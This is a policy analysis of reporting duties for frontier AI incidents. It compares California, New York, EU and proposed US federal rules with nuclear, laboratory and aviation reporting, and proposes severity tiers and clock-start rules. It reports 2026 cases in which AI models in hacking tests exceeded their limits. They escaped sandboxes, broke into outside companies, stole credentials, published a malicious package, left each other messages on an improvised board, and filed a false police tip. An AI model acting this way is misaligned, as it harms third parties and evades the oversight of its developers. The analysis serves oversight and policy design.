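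Under SB 53, large frontier developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries are the state's main source of information about models that the public cannot use. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. If tests on 2 January show that an unreleased model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, the state might not hear about it until the end of March.

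Developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they assess the risks of internal use. The law does not specify what an assessment must contain, and each developer chooses its own methods and capability thresholds. Before or when they release a new model, developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets the systemic-risk criterion, or after the company learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the criterion if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can usually predict from its training plans whether a model will cross the EU threshold, so the notice may come before the model is finished.

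This trigger is easy to apply, like a laboratory's list of select agents, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The experts who led the Code's drafting assumed that it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might soon cross the threshold. If hundreds of models triggered a notice, the Commission would learn little from it about which ones are dangerous.

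Signatories of the Code also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the European market and report their measures to the AI Office. The regulator therefore learns about dangerous abilities, but generally in connection with a release. Neither the two-week notice nor California's quarterly summary requires a prompt warning when a test shows that a model has gained a dangerous ability.

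### Protection for the people who speak up

SB 53 places the duty to report on the company, so it also protects employees who think the company is hiding something. A frontier developer may not prevent or punish disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

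These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher on another team who notices a dangerous ability may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures. The person who used it receives a monthly update on the investigation, which is the kind of feedback that European aviation authorities often fail to give. The company's officers and directors see the disclosures every quarter, except any that accuse them.

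If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But SB 53 has no equivalent of just culture. If an engineer admits to having left the weights exposed by mistake, the law might protect them from punishment for the disclosure, if it reveals a serious enough danger, but it does not rule out punishment for the mistake.

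New York's final act omits whistleblower protections, as MultiState points out. In Europe, the Code lists a policy of not retaliating against whistleblowers as one example of a healthy risk culture, not as a separate commitment. Its lead drafters thought existing legal protections were inadequate and asked the AI Office to open its own whistleblower channel.

### What the companies promise in their own frameworks

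Safety frameworks used to be voluntary, but SB 53 lets California fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. The verbs a developer chooses in its framework can therefore have legal consequences.

Anthropic said in its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy that it "will notify" a US government entity if a model needs stronger protections than the company's baseline safety standard. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that it would "aim to share" information with government authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. OpenAI said in its 2025 Preparedness Framework that it "will release" information about its test results for major deployments, which is a commitment to inform the public rather than notify an authority.

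Anthropic's clause is the easiest of the three to enforce as a notification duty, and it is triggered by a capability, not by harm. A company that says only that it aims to share information can comply without sharing any. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year, so later versions may differ. They can weaken a promise if they publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

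### Federal law and the bills in Congress

The federal government has tried to restrain state AI laws but has not replaced them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so displacing SB 53 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

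Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent or stricter, and a developer can then comply with that instead of the state's reporting requirements. The federal standard does not have to require developers to send reports to California. Designation could spare companies from reporting the same event twice, but the state might then learn of it later or not at all.

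Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would go well beyond the state laws. One, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's four-part definition of a critical safety incident but drops the words about death and bodily injury, so developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. They would have 72 hours to do so after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

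The reasonable-belief test gives a company less room to delay than New York's determination standard, because the deadline can start before the company's lawyers have reached a conclusion. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive them. The bill keeps the quarterly summaries on internal use, but a company would need the under secretary's agreement to use a different schedule.

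The bill does not define "loss of control". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reads the term as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment and argues that some escapes are inevitable because no networked environment is truly secure. If that reading is right, developers could have to report many minor events, as nuclear plants did under the NRC's old "outside the design basis" rule. The reports would also provide the near-miss data that California's law does not collect.

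The second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), also in the U.S. House of Representatives, is the only one of these measures that would require developers to report specific dangerous abilities within days of discovering them. A developer would have seven days to report once it knows or reasonably believes that a covered model has abilities that could materially help with major cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. The same deadline would apply if a model showed, unprompted, that it could greatly speed up AI research in ways the developer believes have serious implications for security or public safety. The commerce secretary would decide which models are covered and would have to require faster reports of imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm.

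The deadline is the same as for a laboratory that identifies a select agent in a sample. But a developer would have no list to check. It would have to judge whether an ability is serious enough, and people could easily disagree about what "could materially enable" covers.

The bill also covers near misses, but only if something other than the developer's own safeguards prevented the harm, such as a user's incompetence or luck. If a safeguard stops an attack at the last moment, this trigger does not apply. Nuclear regulators would want to know about that case too, because it shows how many safeguards were left.

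In exchange, the bill would bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or prosecution, and bar governments from using the information to regulate the company. Authorities could still act on the report to reduce a danger, and they could still enforce the reporting duty or pursue the company with evidence obtained independently. European law gives pilots a similar protection, but the bill protects only the company, not its employees.

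Federal law could still override both sets of state rules. An earlier draft by the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have suspended some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They narrowed that provision before introducing the bill, according to a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Senate negotiators were separately working on a draft that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

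The table covers the main duties in the enacted laws, the EU's voluntary Code and the two House bills.

| Rule | Trigger | Clock start | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | Discovery | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, emergency | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of that risk | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
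| SB 53, internal use | Assessment of catastrophic risk | Regular schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | California Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Determination that one has occurred, as described in December 2025 | 72 hours | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Model meets the systemic-risk criterion | When it does, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission |
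| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, often without harm | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), emergency | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery | 24 hours | Law enforcement agency |
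| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Dangerous ability, evasion of control, weight theft or certain near misses | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days, or sooner for imminent or ongoing risks | Secretary of Commerce |

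## Which events and findings could trigger an AI report

Under most AI rules now in force, developers don't have to report anything urgently until someone is harmed. The three older industries require reports earlier. Reactor operators report departures from an approved design, laboratories report the loss of a listed agent, and pilots report events that endangered an aircraft or could have. Each of these requirements suggests a trigger for frontier developers. The reactor rule on emergency departures from the licence also suggests requiring developers to notify the authorities whenever they depart from their own safety frameworks.

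Two cases from 2026 show how these triggers would work. In one, AI models broke into outside companies' computers during tests. In the other, a developer found that its new model was unusually good at hacking before anyone had used it to do damage.

### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own models, including one it had not released, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026). The models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They ran their own code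 on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found three more intrusions, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find hidden information. The instructions told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

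- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
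- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which reported a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

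### A dangerous ability before any accident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In tests, the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Attackers could use the same ability, so the company gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

According to the system card, a technical report published with the model, Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. Anthropic first spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage the company's own systems. Widespread internal use began six weeks before the announcement.

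Some officials knew about the model before the public did because government organisations were among its outside testers. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* also mentions briefings for the US and UK governments around the time of the announcement. But an official quoted in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) would not say whether the company had briefed the Pentagon.

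### Departure from a safety case

Frontier models have no approved description like a reactor's, so Ortega would require developers to write one. The proposal has three phases:

1. In the preparatory phase, before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer writes a "national security case". This is a safety case arguing that the model does not pose a national security risk, for example through help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The developer must then report as an incident "any event which weakens a claim" in the case.
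2. In the rapid response phase, the developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The agency coordinates containment if necessary.
3. In the phase called "hardening defenses", the agency can investigate the cause and require all relevant developers to change their safety procedures.

Ortega illustrates this with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid. A developer has claimed that its model poses no cyber threat because its safeguards resist jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round them. It then discovers that someone has used the model to prepare deceptive emails to the grid operator's employees. This weakens the claim about the safeguards, so the event is reportable even though nobody has been harmed. The developer calls the agency six hours later, and the agency warns the operator before the attack takes place.

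Ortega argues that this test is easier to apply than the OECD's, which is whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm. Suppose staff at an AI company learn that someone will use their model to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. If no expert on cyberattacks or water systems is on call, the staff may not be able to tell how serious the result could be. With a national security case, they can compare the event with claims the company wrote down in advance.

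Ortega acknowledges that the proposal gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, because a developer that makes fewer claims has fewer incidents to report. Ortega suggests that the government agency review each case before release and insist on at least some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. If the model then helped a beginner spread malicious software, the developer would have to report the incident even if the case had never mentioned such software.

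This makes it harder to leave things out, but it brings back some of the vagueness that Ortega criticises in the OECD's test. Staff may struggle to tell when an event weakens the claim that a risk is acceptable, and Ortega does not say how much evidence would be enough. One successful jailbreak slightly weakens any claim that safeguards are robust, and a popular model may face many attempts a day. A reviewer would probably need to require narrow claims as well as broad ones. For example, a developer could claim that beginners using the model complete no more than a stated share of the steps in a test attack. Staff could then check new results against that limit.

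The proposal best fits the misuse of released models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, cyber operations and biological misuse. Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate", so the company decided when to share it. Under Ortega's rule, Anthropic would have had to report any operation that weakened a claim in its case.

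Ortega's rule would not have covered the test intrusions, because it applies only to incidents caused by publicly deployed systems. If lawmakers extended it to internal use, and a developer's case claimed that its test environment had no route to the internet, an open connection like Anthropic's would contradict that claim even before a model used the connection. Similarly, gas in a reactor's cooling pipe contradicts the assumption that the pipe is full of water.

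The same claim could have led to a report at OpenAI weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and leaving messages for each other on an improvised message board. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged activity that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. According to Axios, OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

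In August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The model's actions could therefore have departed only from a claim about how it would behave, not from a claim that it was isolated.

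The safety case trigger also works badly for Mythos Preview. The developer tests a model before writing its safety case, and if the tests show that the model can hack, an honest developer will not claim otherwise, so there is no claim for the result to weaken. Regulators could instead use the previous model's safety case as the baseline and require a report when the new model no longer fits it. Anthropic's framework similarly requires the company to publish a discussion of any model it releases that is "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. But this requirement applies on release, so it gives the government no early warning.

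The general trend in AI ability is too uncertain and moves too fast for a regulator to use as the baseline instead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen cybersecurity tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval ran from 3 to 13 months, and the estimate came out two months after the announcement. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had cut this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

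### Loss of a listed model

A rule based on the select agent programme would list certain models and require a report when a developer discovers the theft or loss of their weights. But a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals in place, so the developer could check its files every day and find nothing missing.

The trigger would therefore have to be a sign of copying, such as an unexplained transfer of a very large file, a stranger logging in to the server that holds the weights, or the model turning up on someone else's computers. A careful thief might hide the first two, and the third could come months later. A safer rule would require a report of any unauthorised access to the weights, even without proof of copying. Many of these reports would be false alarms, as most reports of lost select agents are.

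Nobody can steal or lose an openly released model, because anyone may download it. Ortega leaves open whether the incident proposal should cover such models, but suggests that the organisation hosting one could be responsible for reporting. If developers had to give notice of an open release, they would need to do so before publication, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Open models also affect how much a theft matters. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer think AI's powerful hacking abilities can be restricted to well-meaning users. If an open model is as capable as the stolen one, the theft hurts the developer but adds little to the public danger. The list should therefore cover only models clearly ahead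 of the open ones, and the government would have to revise it far more often than the select agent list.

The loss trigger would not have required reports of the test intrusions. In the three that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models did not copy themselves out of the company. OpenAI's agents came closer to what such a rule is meant to protect, because they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords for internal systems. A rule about stolen weights would not cover this, but one that included break-ins to the systems protecting them might.

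The wording of a rule would determine whether the Mythos Preview incident had to be reported. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, cites press reports that three people gained access to the model in April through an outside supplier's environment. Anthropic revoked the access and reported no other problems of this kind. There was no sign that anyone had taken the weights, so a rule about copying them would not have applied, but a rule about unauthorised use of a restricted model would have.

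A model with dangerous abilities is a hazard even before anyone gains unauthorized access to it, so a list of reportable findings is more useful here than a trigger based on loss. The select agent rules require laboratories to report listed agents that they identify in samples. An AI rule could similarly list dangerous abilities, name a test for each and require a report when a test shows that a model has the ability.

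A rule could require a report the first time a model completes a listed attack simulation, so staff would not have to decide how dangerous that result was in the real world. Under such a rule, some existing tests would have clearly triggered a report on Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute runs simulated networks in which a model must carry out a complete attack by itself. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up from earlier ones.

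The same model shows two difficulties with such a list. First, tests become too easy. Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the tests that can be marked objectively, so Anthropic had to rely more on trends and on reports from its own staff. Second, a model changes during training. Epoch AI found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. A developer that tested only the early version might honestly conclude that it had nothing unusual to report. The rule would need to specify which versions to test, and someone would have to keep replacing the tests.

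### An occurrence that could have caused harm

The test intrusions easily meet the first half of the aviation trigger, which covers events that endangered someone. Models got into the systems of real companies, took credentials and ran code on machines without the owners' consent. The two companies Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions before it wrote to them.

In California, by contrast, a state official told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's rule, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The official's office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That aim is reasonable, but an attack by a company's own AI agents on another company is not a routine incident.

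The phrase "could have" is much harder to apply to a model than to an aircraft. When two airliners pass too close, the consequences of a collision are clear, and an analyst can list the safeguards that remained. With a model, the outcome depends on what it would have done next, which may differ each time. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it identified the target as real, and an analyst might reasonably have counted this as a safeguard that worked.

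But investigators can rerun an event involving a model, which they cannot do with a flight. Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original records. In most of these reruns, the research model continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been due to luck. The company also built a simulated version of a capture-the-flag test that the model could not solve without going outside its permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

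These figures give some meaning to "could have", as the NRC's calculations of core damage probability do after a reactor event, but they are much less reliable. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Reruns also take time and are possible only if the company has noticed the event, so they are better for grading an event that a company has already reported than for deciding whether to report it.

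The trigger should also not depend on why the model acted as it did. In July, Anthropic thought the intrusions were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the main fault lay in how the tests were set up and not in the models. By September it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had ignored evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm to finish the task. In both accounts a model had entered another company's systems, but a rule that required a report only when a model was misaligned would not have required one in July.

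Arnold and Llerena make a similar criticism of the state laws. These depend on whether a model deceived its developer and raised the risk of catastrophe, which officials often can't determine without the report. Arnold and Llerena suggest three kinds of reportable information instead: anything unexpected, anything that indicates advanced ability in an area such as biology or hacking, and anything that shows a failure of safety or security.

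The Hugging Face attack qualifies on all three counts, and Mythos Preview on the second. This makes the proposal the broadest of those considered here, and possibly too broad, because models often do unexpected things. METR, for example, found that they routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. An AI rule could instead follow the NRC's approach to puzzling reactor behaviour and require developers to describe unexplained behaviour only when they are already reporting another event.

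Anthropic's second search illustrates how the wording of a reporting duty can affect the number of reports. The company scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. A closer review found the four known intrusions and no others of similar or worse severity. A duty to report every sign of internet access would have overwhelmed the regulator, while a duty to report each confirmed entry into an outside system would have produced four reports.

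If the aviation trigger depended on someone's opinion of the danger, OpenAI's warning signs in May and June would probably not have led to a report, because the staff on call thought the test could continue. A factual trigger, such as an agent getting onto a network closed to it, would leave less room for judgement.

For Mythos Preview the occurrence trigger does nothing until the unauthorised users appear. Before that there was a dangerous ability but no event.

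### Departure from the developer's own framework

An AI version of the reactor rule on emergency departures would let a developer depart from its safety framework but require it to tell a regulator that it had done so and why. Kolt and colleagues' list of useful information includes something similar, namely cases where a company's internal procedures failed or where it did not adopt them.

Such a rule would be simple to introduce because California already requires large developers to publish frameworks, and the regulator would not have to write technical standards. The rule could also require a named executive to approve each departure, as a licensed senior operator does at a reactor, and to sign the decision that triggers the report.

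Developers write their own frameworks, and the wording may be unclear. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated it "high" for cybersecurity risk, a first for its models. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

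OpenAI admitted that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Whether or not OpenAI had followed its framework, the trigger would not have produced a report, because a company that believes it has complied has no departure to declare. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring notice when a developer relies on an interpretation that is not in the framework's text to release a model. OpenAI had already published its interpretation in the model's safety report, so a notice would have added little work.

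The framework trigger is also a poor fit for the test intrusions. Anthropic did not decide to connect its tests to the internet, and neither it nor the partner that built them knew about the mistake. A rule that covered accidental departures from the framework would cover the intrusions only if the framework had committed Anthropic to isolating such tests.

A trigger based on departures from a developer's own framework fails more clearly for Mythos Preview, because a developer can follow its framework and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic was worried enough to keep the model from the public, but stated that this decision did not stem from its framework's requirements. The company went further than its own rules demanded, so there was no departure to report.

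If companies had to report when a model reached a threshold in their own frameworks, what they reported would depend on where each had set its thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026). A threshold trigger would have required OpenAI to report Astra, but it would not have covered Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. To get reports of both, the government has to set its own list of abilities that require a report.

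### Three tiers of severity

None of the four triggers is enough alone. The most useful parts of each are those staff can check against a log, a test result or a signed decision. The table sorts these parts into three tiers. The top tier covers events that may still be hurting someone or that nobody can reverse. The middle tier covers failed safeguards and newly found hazards, and the bottom tier covers information that is useful mainly in bulk.

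| Tier | Event or finding | What staff can check | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A model breaks into a system outside the developer's control | Network logs and records of the model's actions | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four intrusions |
| 1 | Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a listed model | Access and transfer logs | None in these cases |
| 1 | A released model is helping with an attack on critical infrastructure | Customer activity and warnings from the target | None in these cases |
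| 2 | An agent gets onto a network that was closed to it | Network logs | OpenAI's warning signs in late May |
| 2 | Outsiders use a restricted model | Account records | Mythos Preview through a supplier |
| 2 | A model passes a listed test of dangerous ability | Test results | Mythos Preview's attack simulations |
| 2 | A developer knowingly departs from its safety framework | A signed decision | None in these cases |
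| 3 | An event weakens a broad claim in a safety case, or a developer relies on a disputed reading of its framework | Regular internal review | The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex |

An event can move to a higher tier. For example, if outsiders using a restricted model turned out to have gained access to its weights, the event would move from the middle tier to the top one. Reactor operators similarly report changes of emergency class.

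Arnold and Llerena would put the Hugging Face attack in a lower tier. They think that only a few of the most severe incidents need a rapid response and that many others, including ones like this, could have later deadlines so that the company can concentrate on repairs. They also suggest requiring a short notice for a wide range of events and detailed disclosures for a narrower range. That suggestion is sound and would suit the bottom two tiers. But the companies that Anthropic's models attacked did not know they had been attacked, and stolen credentials remain useful until their owner changes them. A brief early notice takes the developer little effort and may protect somebody who is still exposed.

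Placing a listed ability in the middle tier is also debatable. It is there because there may be nothing to contain when a model passes a test, but the government can still do a good deal with the information. California's bulletin on Mythos Preview told public bodies to fix critical software flaws faster and secure their most powerful accounts, because such a model shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. The bulletin appeared three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and nine weeks after its staff began using the model widely. An earlier report could have given those bodies more time, although officials would have had to keep the details confidential until the flaws were fixed.

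Three of the tests are too uncertain to use as triggers: whether an event could have led to a catastrophe, whether a model meant to deceive anyone, and whether its abilities are ahead of the trend. Each would take weeks to analyze, and experts might still disagree. These questions are better suited to a follow-up report.

Even an easily verified trigger won't lead to a report if nobody checks for it. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and found the first three intrusions the next day. The earliest of those three dated from April. Another, from January, went unnoticed for about seven months. In a letter to the company, Congressman Greg Casar (2026) argued that nothing in its answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the intrusions. He also complained that Anthropic had not answered when asked whether it had told any government body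 when its models acted outside their permitted environments.

Ortega does not specify how actively developers should look for incidents. For the triggers in the top two tiers, a minimum would be to keep network logs for every test of a dangerous ability and review them soon after each test. Anthropic has since acknowledged that checking the internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

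## When the clock should start and how long it should run

How soon the authorities hear of an event can depend more on when the clock starts than on how long the deadline is. One of Anthropic's models broke into an outside system in April 2026, and the company did not find out until 24 July. A rule giving it 24 hours from discovery would not have required a report until 25 July.

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights at noon on 2 June, and the law gives the developer 72 hours to report the theft. The clock could start at any of five points.

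| Clock start | What happens | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The thief copies the weights | 2 June | 5 June |
| When staff should have known | A monitoring tool flags the transfer, but nobody reads the alert | 4 June | 7 June |
| Discovery | An engineer reads the alert and realises that someone has copied the weights | 20 June | 23 June |
| Formal declaration | The head of security declares an emergency | 22 June | 25 June |
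| Finding of a defect | Investigators conclude that a flaw in the access controls let the thief in | 14 July | 17 July |

The theft and the 72 hours are the same in every row, but the last due date is six weeks after the first.

### What each start encourages

If the clock starts when the event occurs, a company cannot gain time by ignoring signs of an incident or arguing about definitions. This works when nobody could miss the event. Under the reactor rule in eCFR, the hours for nonemergency events run from their occurrence, and control room operators notice a reactor trip at once. But in the example above, the report is due 15 days before the engineer reads the alert. The company is already in breach when it discovers the theft, so it may decide that saying nothing is safer than admitting both the theft and the missed deadline. The reactor rule also covers faults that staff discover up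 to three years after they occur, and for those the clock can sensibly start only at discovery.

Starting the clock at discovery is fairer, but it rewards a company for not looking, as with the laboratory that rarely counts its vials. It also leaves open whose discovery counts. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes an outside laboratory's test in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. If only the outside laboratory notices such a break-in, the rule has to specify whether the developer's clock has started. It probably should, since otherwise a developer could delay learning of its failures by hiring someone else to run the tests.

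Starting the clock when staff should have known about a hazard removes the incentive to leave alerts unread. But someone has to decide afterwards what a competent company would have noticed, so the company cannot be sure of its deadline at the time. The test is therefore better for setting penalties than deadlines, unless the rule lists in advance which signs start the clock.

A formal declaration leaves a precise time on record, but the company chooses when to make it.

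Starting the clock at a finding produces the fewest false alarms, because the company has finished investigating by then. It also gives the company a reason to investigate slowly or never reach a conclusion. Boeing never reached one about the missing alert. Companies may wait for a conclusion even when no deadline depends on it. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government after discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

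### Fifteen minutes to declare an emergency

Nuclear plants must be able to assess, classify and declare an emergency within 15 minutes. Under *Appendix E to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations, the 15 minutes start when instruments show operators that conditions have passed an emergency level, even if the operators don't yet understand what the readings mean.

This is in effect a should-have-known clock, but it leaves little to argue about because the company agrees the initial emergency levels with the state and local authorities, and the NRC approves them. The company reviews the levels with those authorities every year.

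Operators may not treat the 15 minutes as a grace period to repair the plant and avoid declaring an emergency. They may take urgent steps to protect the public first, as long as the delay does not deprive the authorities of their chance to act.

After the declaration, the plant must be able to notify state and local agencies within another 15 minutes. The public warning system, which generally covers people within about ten miles, has a design target of about 15 minutes more. People nearby could therefore be warned about 45 minutes after the instruments show an emergency, not counting the time officials need to decide. The plant must also notify the NRC within an hour of the declaration, which is at most 75 minutes after the instruments show the emergency if the plant declares on time.

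### When hours matter

Reactors need such short deadlines because people near the plant may still have time to shelter or leave. Each plant's operator must estimate how long an evacuation would take and, between censuses, update the estimate if population growth adds 30 minutes or 25%, whichever is less. An extra half hour is enough to require a new estimate, so a report the next morning could come too late.

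The equivalent test for an AI event is whether anyone outside the company could do something useful in the next few hours that they could not do next week.

An attack in progress passes this test easily. The target can disconnect its machines or change its passwords, and it may not know that it needs to.

A model acting outside its developer's control usually calls for prompt notification too. If it is running on computers that the developer cannot switch off, the authorities may have to find someone who can. Even if the developer has already stopped it, the owners of any stolen passwords still need a warning.

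Stolen weights are a harder case because nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. A one-terabyte file takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and less over a faster one. During the transfer, police or a hosting company might still be able to block it or seize the receiving server. After a week, a report would mainly serve to warn likely targets, which is still worth doing but less urgent.

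Reporting a test result that needs repeating can wait for days, because the model is not attacking anyone in the meantime. Staff need that time to repeat the test and read the records. Mythos Preview completed the Cooling Tower attack simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. If that is its true success rate, a single run would have had a 70% chance of failing. A single success can also mislead, for example if a mistake in the test makes it too easy.

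Seven days should be enough for most tests, and a developer that needs longer could report a provisional result. But the longer deadline makes sense only while few people can use the model. A developer that plans to release it in three days should report before the release. Weeks are acceptable for explaining why a safeguard failed, or for judging whether several weak results together undermine a safety case.

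### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model already available to the public, generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim it had seen someone "matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

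Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, gives the dates:

- **18 July, 11:27 p.m.:** the model submits the tip.
- **28 September:** Anthropic discovers it.
- **7 October:** Anthropic tells the police.
- **9 October:** Anthropic publishes a report on this and other incidents.

The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The delay was actually 81 days. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to report it.

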